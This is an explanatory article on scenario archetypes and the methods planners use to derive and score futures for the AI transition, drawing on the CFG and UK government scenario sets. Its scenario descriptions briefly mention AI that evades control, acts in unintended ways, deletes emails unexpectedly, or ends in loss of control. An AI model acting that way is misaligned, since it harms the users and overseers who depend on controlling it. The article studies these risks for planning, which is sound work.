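# Scenario archetypes for the AI transition and how planners use them

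## What is a scenario archetype?

A scenario archetype is a named type of future that stands for many detailed futures with the same basic structure. Planners use archetypes when they must choose laws, budgets or strategies without knowing which future they will face. The idea comes from scenario planning, a practice that began in American military analysis in the 1950s, reached large companies by the 1970s and entered global environmental studies in the 1990s. Scenario planning for artificial intelligence is more recent. The British government, for example, built its first AI scenarios in 2023.

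A few AI terms need defining first. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The definition goes back to the analyst Holden Karnofsky in 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasters often translate it into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) roughly means a system that can do most paid work as well as people do. Such a system might still not be transformative if firms were slow to adopt it, because the definition of transformative AI depends on effects rather than ability. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, which are the numbers that encode what the model has learned.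 Open weights matter so much to the question of who controls AI because the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Forecasts, scenarios and archetypes

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability attached. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median estimate was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Events will eventually provide evidence for or against such a claim.

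A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, and its writers need not think it likely. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, contains five. In one, Augmented Growth, AI keeps improving, labour markets adapt, international standards keep most systems secure, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms. An official drafting a policy on retraining workers can ask how it would fare in that scenario and in one where lost jobs do not return.

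A scenario archetype keeps the structure of a scenario and drops most of the detail. For example, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses *power concentration* as one of four broad classes of AI crisis, alongside loss of control, AI combined with biological threats, and AI combined with cyber threats. Stories about a company, a general or a president could all fit the power concentration class. A planner who wants to know whether courts could still restrain whoever gains power may not need to choose between those stories.

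The same paper also suggests how much the list depends on its purpose. It favors classes with a clear trigger event or a tangible harm, because those make it easier to say when a crisis has begun. That is sensible for emergency planning, but it makes a gradual deterioration with no clear start less likely to be included.

*Exploring the usefulness of scenario archetypes in science-policy processes* (Sitas, Harmáčková and colleagues, 2019) explains that researchers can group scenarios into archetypes, sometimes called "scenario families", when they share underlying storylines, assumptions and trends in the forces driving change. An archetype is flawed if it groups futures that call for different responses. Planners can notice this flaw in advance, whereas they have to wait for events to show that a forecast was wrong.

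### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Herman Kahn developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, to show that some sequences of events could lead to much worse outcomes than others. Millett (2009) stresses in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn used the word "scenario" in its sense at the time, the synopsis of a play or film. His plots were hypothetical, and he saw no need for probabilities in them.

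Kahn had almost no history to learn from, since no two nuclear powers had fought a full-scale war. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded in the 1960s, therefore recommends scenarios as artificial "case histories" that partly make up for the shortage of real ones. Scenarios also force analysts to work through details that they could skip in an abstract discussion. The institute acknowledges in passing that scenarios may be of little or no help with the possibilities they leave out.

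Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, brought the method into business. Wack (1985) objected in *Scenarios* that forecasts are right most of the time, so managers learn to trust them. But forecasters assume that tomorrow will look much like today, which leaves managers unprepared for the one large change that makes a strategy obsolete. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

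Wack's first attempt at an alternative was disappointing. His group at Shell's French company crossed two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil market, to get four scenarios. These led to obvious and conflicting strategies that helped nobody make a decision. It did help to separate what was still uncertain from the coming effects of events that had already happened. Wack's example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which makes a flood downstream some days later predictable. By 1973 his team saw a steep rise in oil prices as predictable in the same way, though its date, its size and the reactions of governments remained uncertain.

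To describe how governments would react to an oil shock, Wack's team "borrowed the concept of archetypes from psychology". They reasoned that just as a person can be part introvert and part extrovert, a government would mix two pure responses, leaving matters to the market and directing the economy from above. They expected West Germany to lean towards the first and France towards the second. An archetype in this sense is a pure type that no real country had to match exactly.

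The oil embargo of October 1973 made the method famous. Most of this story comes from Wack, who ran the programme, so it warrants some caution, though he is also frank about failure. He writes that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning at Shell had never really been about predicting the future. Wack wanted to change the picture of the world on which managers based their decisions.

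### Dator's four futures and the Global Scenario Group

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, came to archetypes by collecting. He gathered images of the future from corporate plans, politicians' speeches, laws, opinion polls, science fiction and the last chapters of books on other subjects. In the end, as Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, recounts, nearly all of them went into four piles:

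- **Continued growth.** The economy keeps expanding. Dator calls this the official view of all modern governments.
- **Collapse.** Society falls to a lower stage of development or dies out, whether from war, environmental damage, disease or something else.
- **Discipline.** People find growth harmful or unsustainable and reorganise life around survival, fair distribution or a set of fundamental values.
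- **Transformation.** Technology changes life itself, including human life, into a new form. Robotics and artificial intelligence come first on Dator's list of causes.

*Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009) calls these four "archetypes" and says that Dator had worked with them for three decades. Dator insists that none of them is a best or worst case, and he holds that all four are equally probable in the long run. He gives no calculation for this, and it probably works better as a workshop rule than as an estimate, because participants would dismiss collapse as unlikely if they were allowed to. Dator reports that clients generally preferred not to discuss it.

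The other influential set came from environmental researchers in the Global Scenario Group, which Paul Raskin convened in 1995. The group's founding paper, *Branch Points*, by Gallopín, Hammond and colleagues, divides possible futures into three families. In *Conventional Worlds*, present patterns continue. In *Barbarization*, the world changes fundamentally for the worse, and in *Great Transitions*, it changes fundamentally for the better. Each family has two variants. Conventional Worlds can rely on free markets (Market Forces) or on strong government action (Policy Reform). In Fortress World, a variant of Barbarization, elites in protected enclaves rule an impoverished majority outside.

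Scenarios written by other groups also fit these families. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international study of the state of nature, reviewed global scenario exercises from after 1995 and found that very different designs shared a common set of archetypal visions. *Scenario Archetypes* went further and sorted more than 160 published scenarios under the group's six variants. Some scenarios fit more than one category. A climate scenario known as A2 appears under both Fortress World and Breakdown, the variant in which civil order collapses, and another, B1, appears in two different families.

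In *Which Future Are We Living In?*, Raskin (2022) looks back after twenty years and describes the world of 2002 as a patchwork of all six variants and the world of 2022 as a different mixture, with Market Forces weaker and Fortress World stronger. He campaigns for a Great Transition, so another observer might judge the proportions differently. But Raskin uses the types much as Wack did, treating the world as a mix of them and asking which is gaining.

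### Inherited templates and fresh axes

A planner who wants archetypes for AI can take them over from someone else or derive new ones.

Dator's four futures are the usual template. His procedure, which he calls deductive forecasting, is to pick any subject and ask what it would look like in each future. A page from the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in California, uses the example of family life, which will have different features under continued growth than under collapse. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025) applies the same four futures to a set of novellas about AI. It changes the template slightly by describing Transformation as a fundamental change in values, whereas Dator's version is about technology remaking life.

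Templates take little effort to use, and they make results from different studies easy to compare. They also make planners consider unwelcome futures. They are weaker for AI because their makers sorted futures by other concerns. Dator's scheme already places advanced AI under Transformation, so a world where one company owns it and a world where everybody does could easily fall into the same category. The Global Scenario Group's families have a related gap. *Scenario Archetypes* reports another classification with a "High-Tech Optimist" type, covering 21 scenarios, and finds no counterpart for it among the group's variants.

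The alternative starts from critical uncertainties, which are factors that are influential and hard to foresee. Each becomes a structural axis, a scale between two contrasting states of the world, and the types are combinations of positions on the axes. The research group Convergence Analysis describes several AI examples. The simplest has a single axis, the time until AGI, on which the economist Anton Korinek marked three points: business as usual, about twenty years, and about five years. Combining the ends of two axes gives four types, as in Wack's French experiment. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) combines political, economic, social and technological factors to reach ten futures for the Earth a thousand years from now. With more than a handful of axes, there are thousands or millions of combinations, so researchers use morphological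 analysis, which lists them all and removes the self-contradictory ones.

Dator would not accept that the two approaches produce the same result. He says his four futures rest on different ideas of how the world works, not on different values of the same variables, and a shared scale would hide those differences. He has a point, since an axis can only capture differences that someone thought to measure. But a planner who has to compare futures on a particular question, such as who controls AI, needs a scale that applies to all of them.

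### Three archetypes for AI

Three archetypes of the second kind cover much of what people hope and fear about the AI transition.

In **concentrated control**, a few people, firms or states direct advanced AI with few checks on them. Everyone else depends on their decisions about who may use it and for what.

In **distributed empowerment**, many actors hold capable AI and ordinary people gain power from it. Wide access alone is not enough, because people can have access to a technology and still lose their bargaining power to it.

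In **accelerating governance lag**, the gap between AI and the institutions that govern it keeps widening, even if laws and regulators improve every year.

These names are descriptive labels, and published sets use other names for the same ideas. "Power concentration" is a near match for the first. The Government Office for Science's Open Frontier scenario partly resembles the second. It scores high on distribution, but many workers lose their jobs and security measures struggle to contain the harms. Raskin's essay describes institutions that no longer fit new problems, which is the third idea applied to the whole planet. The three can also overlap. For example, a company might gain control of advanced AI because regulators had fallen behind.

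### Why planners use archetypes for AI

AI is hard to forecast, so planners can't easily rely on a forecast instead of scenarios. Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way, but many of the largest questions about AI have no similar cases. Convergence Analysis points out that nobody can count how often humanity has come safely through the arrival of transformative AI. Even ordinary AI questions are difficult. One analysis found that the crowd in a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. Two other analysts, using a different set of questions, thought that verdict too harsh but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most. Planners are in roughly the position Kahn was in with nuclear war, so it is reasonable for them to use invented cases.

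Causes also interact. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the predecessor of the 2026 set, lists the main unknowns about the most advanced models: their capabilities, ownership, safety, use, and geopolitical setting. It warns that these uncertainties will affect one another in unpredictable ways. Convergence Analysis notes that most people, considering each question separately, would prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, and would prefer safety to be easy rather than hard to achieve. Yet if safety did prove easy, the benefits of AI might make the earlier date better. The best answer to one question can therefore depend on the answer to another, which a planner who studies each trend separately will miss.

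Forecasts also differ on how fast AI will advance. Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and had moved to about 2033 by early 2026. The 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a 69-year gap between two similar-sounding questions. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, and the Metaculus question sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. But people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. In one tournament, subject experts and skilled forecasters took part in months of organised debate without their estimates of AI risk converging.

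Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to defence planning. Officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and being unprepared would be very damaging. They still see value in forecasts, since trends in computing power and investment are informative about the near term. Convergence Analysis likewise treats scenarios as a complement to forecasting. Few strategies will work in every future, so a planner who has compared several scenarios will often still need to forecast which group of them is more likely, which is a much narrower question than when AGI will arrive.

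## How are a few archetypes derived from many possible futures?

Ten yes-or-no questions about AI have 1,024 possible sets of answers. That is too many to write up as scenarios or test a policy against, so planners need a way to reduce them to a handful. They can limit themselves to two axes from the start. They can list every combination and delete the ones that make no sense. They can also score how strongly each development favours or hinders the others, and keep the combinations that are consistent with those scores.

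### The two-by-two matrix

*Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) notes that crossing two axes to get four futures is so common that researchers have called it the standard approach. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) describes the textbook version. A workshop agrees on a question and a time horizon. Participants list the forces that could affect the answer, first alone and then together, and sort them into clusters. They describe two extreme but plausible outcomes for each cluster, then rank the clusters by impact and uncertainty. The two clusters that rank highest on both become the axes. Small groups then write a story for each of the four corners.

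If participants find a corner implausible, the two factors are not independent, and the textbook advice is to merge them and bring in another factor from the list. For example, a group might pick the cost of training AI and the number of firms that can afford it. Participants would find it implausible that thousands of firms could afford very expensive training, so the group has only one axis.

The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, used a matrix of this kind for a meeting on the global governance of AI in October 2024. Delegates from member and non-member countries, business and trade unions took part. One axis was how much priority the global system gives to safety and responsibility, and the other was how much it gives to inclusion and access. In the best corner, AI is trustworthy and benefits everyone, and in the worst it is neither safe nor shared. In the other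 two, the world gets either safety or inclusion at the expense of the other.

Both axes run from bad to good, so a scenario's position on the grid also ranks it. That suits a discussion of whether safety rules might shut out poorer countries, which were a focus of the meeting. But the axes leave out how capable AI becomes and who owns it. A world where AI progress stalled and a world where AI outperforms every expert could easily fall in the same corner. The OECD describes its method as guided by the matrix but not limited to it, so the stories could still cover these factors.

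Besides the number of axes, Roth and colleagues object to how each axis is defined. They examine a published grid on digital transformation, in which the policy axis runs from laissez-faire to a state that actively builds new systems. A socialist command economy has no place on that axis, so the grid covers only part of the possible range. They would split each axis into two yes-or-no questions, such as whether policy is laissez-faire and whether it is proactive. Splitting both axes gives four questions and 16 combinations, compared with four combinations in the original grid. Some of the 16 are probably nonsense, but others are real possibilities that the original grid left out.

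A guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) includes a sample axis for the pace of AI adoption that runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". Because the axis combines speed with equity, it leaves out adoption that is rapid and uneven, which many people would consider the main danger.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis starts with all the axes that seem to matter, including those with more than two possible conditions. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 axes, including how suddenly AI capabilities jump, how intense the race between countries becomes and what kind of international governance exists. Four of the axes have four conditions each and ten have three, which makes 15,116,544 combinations.

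In a step called cross-consistency assessment, a group compares each condition with every condition on the other axes and rejects the pairs that contradict each other. A patient group can do this because there are only about a thousand pairs, whereas nobody could inspect all fifteen million futures. If the group decides, say, that a very sudden jump is impossible with the current type of AI, it removes every future that contains both. With yes-or-no axes, rejecting one pair removes a quarter of all the combinations.

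This efficiency also makes mistakes more serious, because wrongly rejecting one pair removes a quarter of the combinations. Checking pairs will also miss a contradiction that only appears when three conditions meet. And analysts are constantly tempted to reject a pair because it seems unlikely or dull, when they should only be judging whether it is possible.

### Cross-impact balance

Many pairs of factor states neither contradict each other nor fit naturally together. For instance, fast AI progress makes it harder, but not impossible, for regulators to keep up. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a method from 2001 that can handle such cases. Experts score how each state of one factor affects each state of every other factor, usually on a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours). A future counts as consistent if, for every factor,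 the rest of that future supports the factor's state at least as strongly as any alternative.

This example uses three axes: the pace of AI progress, the number of actors who control advanced AI, and whether institutions keep up with it. The scores are invented for illustration. Each row shows how a state on one axis affects the states on the other two.

| If this holds | Fast progress | Gradual progress | Few control AI | Many control AI | Institutions keep pace | Institutions lag |
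|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | – | +2 | −2 | −3 | +3 |
| Gradual progress | – | – | −2 | +2 | +3 | −3 |
| Few control AI | −1 | +1 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Many control AI | +1 | −1 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Institutions keep pace | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | – | – |
| Institutions lag | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

One possible future combines fast progress, control of AI by many and lagging institutions. Lagging institutions score +3 from fast progress, so they fit. Fast progress scores +1 from control by many and +2 from lagging institutions, so it also fits. But control by many scores −2 from fast progress and −1 from lagging institutions, a total of −3, while control by few would score +3, so this future is inconsistent. Repeating the sums for all eight combinations leaves two consistent futures: one with fast progress, control by few and lagging institutions, and one with gradual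 progress, control by many and institutions that keep pace.

If the experts changed their minds on one point and decided that fast progress spreads control, perhaps because new methods leak quickly to competitors, the +2 and −2 in the top row would swap places. The future with few in control would drop out, and the one that failed earlier (fast progress, many in control and lagging institutions) would replace it. The arithmetic would be as sound as before, but a planner would be preparing for a different future.

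The method is most useful for tracing indirect effects. Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can approve, reject or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, and only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly. Most people would struggle to see that from the scores.

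The method also requires many judgements. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, applied it to Germany's energy transition with 15 factors of three states each, which requires 1,890 scores. They observe that the experts are usually a small, hand-picked group whose consensus can reflect the views of its most dominant members. *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* lists similar complaints and proposes asking a crowd. Ross and Ross instead had one language model play a panel of five experts. This may do more to save time than to reduce bias, because five roles played by one model don't provide five independent opinions.

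Ross and Ross also tested how uncertainty in the scores affects consistency, which seems more valuable. They attached a confidence level to every score, varied each score at random according to that level, and measured how often a scenario remained consistent. In the three-axis example, a test like this could show how much the future with few in control depends on one score. They caution that a scenario can pass the consistency test without making a coherent story.

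This method and morphological analysis both produce end states rather than sequences of events, as Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi point out in *Polyscene* (2026). An end state can be free of contradictions and still be unreachable from the present. The researchers' program starts from a recorded situation and searches for the outcomes that a limited number of events could bring about. One test covered six countries, which form 15 pairs, each at war or at peace, so there are 32,768 possible combinations. Starting from the relations of 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program reached eight of them. Each of the three wars that broke out among these countries by January 2026 appears at the end of a scenario. However, they published the program after those wars had begun, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

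### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used morphological analysis to build the scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). CFG published an unusually detailed account of the method, so readers can follow each choice.

The team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, although its published lists name only 22. It then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped a global recession as too indirect a cause, since a recession would affect AI mainly through funding, and job losses as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. In 2026, by contrast, the Government Office for Science gave labour displacement its own axis. Either choice can be right, since an official who plans for unemployment needs scenarios in which it varies.

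The nine remaining parameters are statements that turn out either true or false:

- AI agents reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps.
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
- Guardrails on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers have a method for keeping AI to their goals even when people can no longer check its work (scalable alignment).
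- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations.
- The American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to win an AI race.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI.

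Nine statements with two possible values each give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG then removed the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and describes four rules for doing so.

The rule closest to pure logic concerns leads. One developer cannot be a year ahead of everybody while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, unless a treaty has put an international project in front. If the front-runner is American, this is a true contradiction. If it is Chinese, the American "lead" is below zero and therefore also less than a year, so both statements can hold. The rule assumes an American front-runner, which was reasonable in 2025 but is a belief about the world. (In explaining the rule, CFG describes the narrow lead as "at least 1 year". That reverses its own definition, and the rule would make no sense under it.)

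Another rule excludes scenarios that have an arms race but no automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not treat AI as a security priority until it began to accelerate its own progress. This causal claim is debatable, because governments act on what they expect, and two rivals could each spend tens of billions in the hope of automating research first.

A third rule removes every future in which AI research is not automated and scalable alignment is unsolved. The team argues that less capable AI poses less risk of misalignment, so whether alignment is solved matters less. The two conditions are compatible, and both held in early 2025, when the team was finishing its work.

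The clearest example of a choice is CFG's decision to leave out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. CFG considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, and it states that the exclusion was "not because it is unlikely". (The formula printed beside the rule for this exclusion pairs open-weight models with failed guardrails, the opposite of what the text describes.) The omitted combination is close to distributed empowerment. A reader who saw only the finished set might conclude that powerful open models always lead to disaster, which CFG never argued.

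Together, the four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The rule about leads removes only 64 on its own, and the other three remove 238 more.

The researchers then sorted the remaining futures into about ten clusters. They began with situations they thought the set had to include, such as a tight race between the United States and China with automated research and no treaty. Then they asked whether changing another parameter, such as the availability of open-weight models, would alter what the situation meant for decisions. If not, they merged the variants. They had no fixed target for the number of clusters, but they expected readers to manage about ten at most.

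The team revised the set again after twenty outside experts from academia, civil society and government reviewed the drafts. The arms-race scenario originally ended in acute conflict. After some feedback that rival powers might settle into a long stand-off, the team wrote both endings. It also revised the fast-progress scenario after competitive Chinese open-weight models appeared. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each.

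| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI meets technical limits and settles into useful but narrow products | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies deploy capable agents and tighten their hold on the market | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows the training of larger models | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
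| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | AI research becomes fully automated and superintelligence follows | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

The endings of Plateau differ greatly because of one event. They share a history until mid-2027, in which progress slows and the leading company bets on one enormous training run. In A Bright Winter, the run disappoints and AI stocks crash, but by 2029 cheap, modest AI tools are everywhere and people have had time to adapt. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds. A rival soon releases an open-weight model of similar ability, outsiders break its guardrails, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments. An official would want quite different policies for these two worlds, so Plateau arguably contains two archetypes.

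Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its five scenarios to readers with two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. The result is very like a two-by-two matrix, although the team started with nine parameters and 512 combinations. This is a sensible way to present the scenarios, as long as readers don't mistake it for the method used to find them.

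### How the British government chose its 2023 set

The British scenarios of 2023 were developed through a similar process on a smaller scale, with contributions from more than 70 experts. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the official record from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes how the team collected 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five axes, from capability to global cooperation. The team then described two extreme outcomes for 2030 for each axis, which gives 32 combinations. GO-Science calls this an "unrealistically binary simplification" that was necessary to narrow the list, and the team put the detail back in afterwards.

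Grouping so many uncertainties tied some of them together. At one end of the access axis, big technology companies own most systems, each model needs heavy investment, and chips and data are scarce. At the other end, start-ups and open-source developers thrive, and models are cheap to build. The grid included only the extremes, so it had no cell for a world between them where models are cheap to build but a few companies still own them.

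The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent, which eliminated 19 futures and left 13. Experts then voted, and the team used the votes to help choose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. A vote brings in more opinions than CFG's internal discussions did at the same stage. But voters choose individual scenarios rather than a set, and the most dramatic futures may well attract the most votes.

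GO-Science's decision to exclude any largely benign future shaped the set more than the vote did. It excluded such futures because the scenarios had to assume no new action by the British government, so that officials could test their own ideas against them, and most of the experts believed that good outcomes would require such action. As a result, no scenario scores above 3 out of 5 on global cooperation, and the two with open access score 1 and 2 on safety. When the office updated the set in 2026, it added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

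### Logic and judgement

Abdelwahed and colleagues collect the usual standards for scenarios. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to its audience, and the scenarios in a set should differ in structure. Consistency is mainly a question of logic, while the other standards depend on how the world works and on who will use the scenarios.

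Logic therefore plays a smaller role than one might expect from the large numbers. It determines how many combinations there are, which are truly contradictory and which futures follow from a table of scores. People choose the axes and their endpoints, supply the scores and decide when two futures are similar enough to merge. In the CFG study, the only rule close to a contradiction removed an eighth of the combinations. Nearly all the rest of the narrowing, from 25 parameters to nine and from 448 combinations to five scenarios, relied on judgement.

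Reliance on judgement is no reason to distrust the result, since much of what experts know about politics and technology is judgement. But readers may take a future's absence from the set as evidence that it cannot happen. Written rules reduce this risk somewhat, because a planner with a different purpose can reverse them. A ministry deciding whether to restrict open-weight models should probably restore the combination that CFG left out, which would bring back 70 futures without changing the other rules. If the scenarios came from a two-by-two matrix, the ministry would have to start again from the list of forces, because the workshop never combined the factors it set aside.

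## How is an archetype placed on the axes?

Once planners have reduced thousands of combinations to a handful of futures, they state exactly how those futures differ, usually by scoring each one on every structural axis. The full list of scores is the future's profile. A profile leaves out nearly everything that makes a scenario worth reading, but readers can quickly see which futures share a feature, and anyone who disagrees can dispute a specific score.

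### Six axes for 2030

The five British scenarios of June 2026 are a good worked example because the Government Office for Science prints a score from 1 to 5 beside each part of each scenario. It uses six axes.

| Axis | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows; AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities and learns from its mistakes |
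| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, and the public has limited access to it | Many compete at the frontier, open-weight models match closed ones, and everyone can afford the best systems |
| Security | AI often acts in unintended ways and evades control; misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended and stays under control; misuse is less frequent and less severe |
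| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and with tight limits on its autonomy | AI runs through business and daily life, with wide access and autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers and creates few new roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry over AI drives conflict and disrupts supply chains | Rivalry continues, but nations agree on shared standards and supply chains are fairly stable |

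The two ends of each axis are the lowest and highest outcomes the office considers plausible for 2030, given where things stood in 2026. A 1 on capability therefore still means AI much more capable than the systems of 2026. In Slow Burn, which has that score, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. A 1 on adoption still means widespread use, because AI had already spread so far by 2026. A 5 on security allows some malicious use, since nobody could prevent all of it.

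This choice spreads the scenarios out. If 1 meant no AI at all and 5 meant the most powerful AI imaginable, all five might well have received the same score. But the scores can only be compared within one set of scenarios. In the 2023 edition, GO-Science tied the bottom of the capability axis to systems that respond when called upon, under human oversight. By 2026, AI agents were already carrying out long tasks alone, and the bottom of the axis had moved up. The top of the cooperation axis moved down. In 2023 it meant that countries shared resources, aligned their regulations and fought less, whereas the 2026 version allows the military competition over AI to continue. The 2023 scenario AI Disappoints and its successor, Slow Burn, both score 3 on cooperation, but on different scales.

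High scores also aren't always good. A 5 on security is good, but a 5 on labour displacement is bad for most workers, so adding up a scenario's six scores would not give planners a meaningful total.

### The five British profiles

These are the scores that the office gives in its narratives.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
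| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Comparing scenarios with the same capability is the most instructive. AI progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones. Businesses can adapt these models at little cost, which raises adoption, but criminals can also remove their safeguards, which lowers security.

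An archetype's capability score does not by itself determine its level of unemployment. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 on capability, which means AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people still check most of the work, many new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms hand over whole projects to AI, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones.

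Equal scores can have different causes. Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4 on security. In Slow Burn, investment cuts have held back safety research and AI agents still unexpectedly delete emails, but defences generally keep up with attackers. In Transformation Economy, AI is far more capable, and it usually behaves well because research has made major progress. A planner deciding whether to fund safety research would want to know which scenario a score of 4 came from.

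The office also presents each profile as a radar chart with a written description, and some descriptions differ from the scores in the narratives. The Slow Burn description puts security at around 5 instead of 4, and labour displacement just above 0, which is outside the scale. The Augmented Growth description puts cooperation at around 4 instead of 5. The office also states in an annex that Slow Burn's score for access went up from 1 to 2, but the narrative gives it a 3. The narrative scores are better to use because the office explains each one in the accompanying text.

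A less obvious problem is that an axis can combine several factors. The distribution axis covers how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, how far open-weight models lag behind, and whether ordinary users can afford AI. In Transformation Economy, which scores 1, two American companies hold nearly the whole market and open-weight models are about 18 months behind, yet AI is affordable for most purposes. In Take-Off, which scores 2, a single partnership between the American government and leading companies controls the most advanced systems, and the public can afford systems about six months behind them. Take-Off scores higher even though its narrative describes the partnership as having "extreme power". This order makes much more sense if the axis gives the most weight to public access rather than to control of the technology.

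### Measuring the distance between two futures

Profiles make it possible to calculate how far apart two futures are. The simplest measure takes the difference between their scores on each axis, ignores the sign, and adds up the results. For futures *a* and *b* with scores on *n* axes:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|

The six differences between Transformation Economy and Take-Off are 2, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 0, for a total distance of 8. The maximum for six five-point axes is 24. The office does not publish distances, but they can be calculated from its scores.

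| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | – | – | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | – | – | – | 8 |

Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair, and Slow Burn and Take-Off are the furthest apart.

Planners can use such a table to check whether a set of scenarios is varied enough. The program that Abdelwahed and colleagues built counts two scenarios as different if they end with different values on any factor the analyst has chosen. All five British scenarios would pass this test. But it treats a gap of one point the same as a gap of four, so it cannot help a planner who has time for only three scenarios choose the most varied set.

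Distances can help planners choose a set of scenarios, but the choice depends on the rule they use. The three scenarios with the largest total distance, 40 points, are Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, but Slow Burn and Augmented Growth are only 9 apart. A planner who wanted to avoid any close pair would replace Slow Burn with Open Frontier, which lowers the total to 38 but keeps every pair at least 12 apart. Planners don't always want variety. The Department of Health and Social Care picked Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, a set that includes the closest pair, because it wanted to assume advanced AI.

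### What a distance takes for granted

There are other ways to measure distance. *Measuring Diversity of Game Scenarios* (2024), which deals with the varied settings that designers create for games, calls the sum of absolute differences the Manhattan distance and lists several alternatives:

- **Euclidean distance** is the straight-line distance, which gives extra weight to a large gap on a single axis. It leaves the closest and furthest British pairs unchanged.
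- **Hamming distance** counts the axes on which two profiles differ at all. Every British pair differs on five or six, so it barely separates them.
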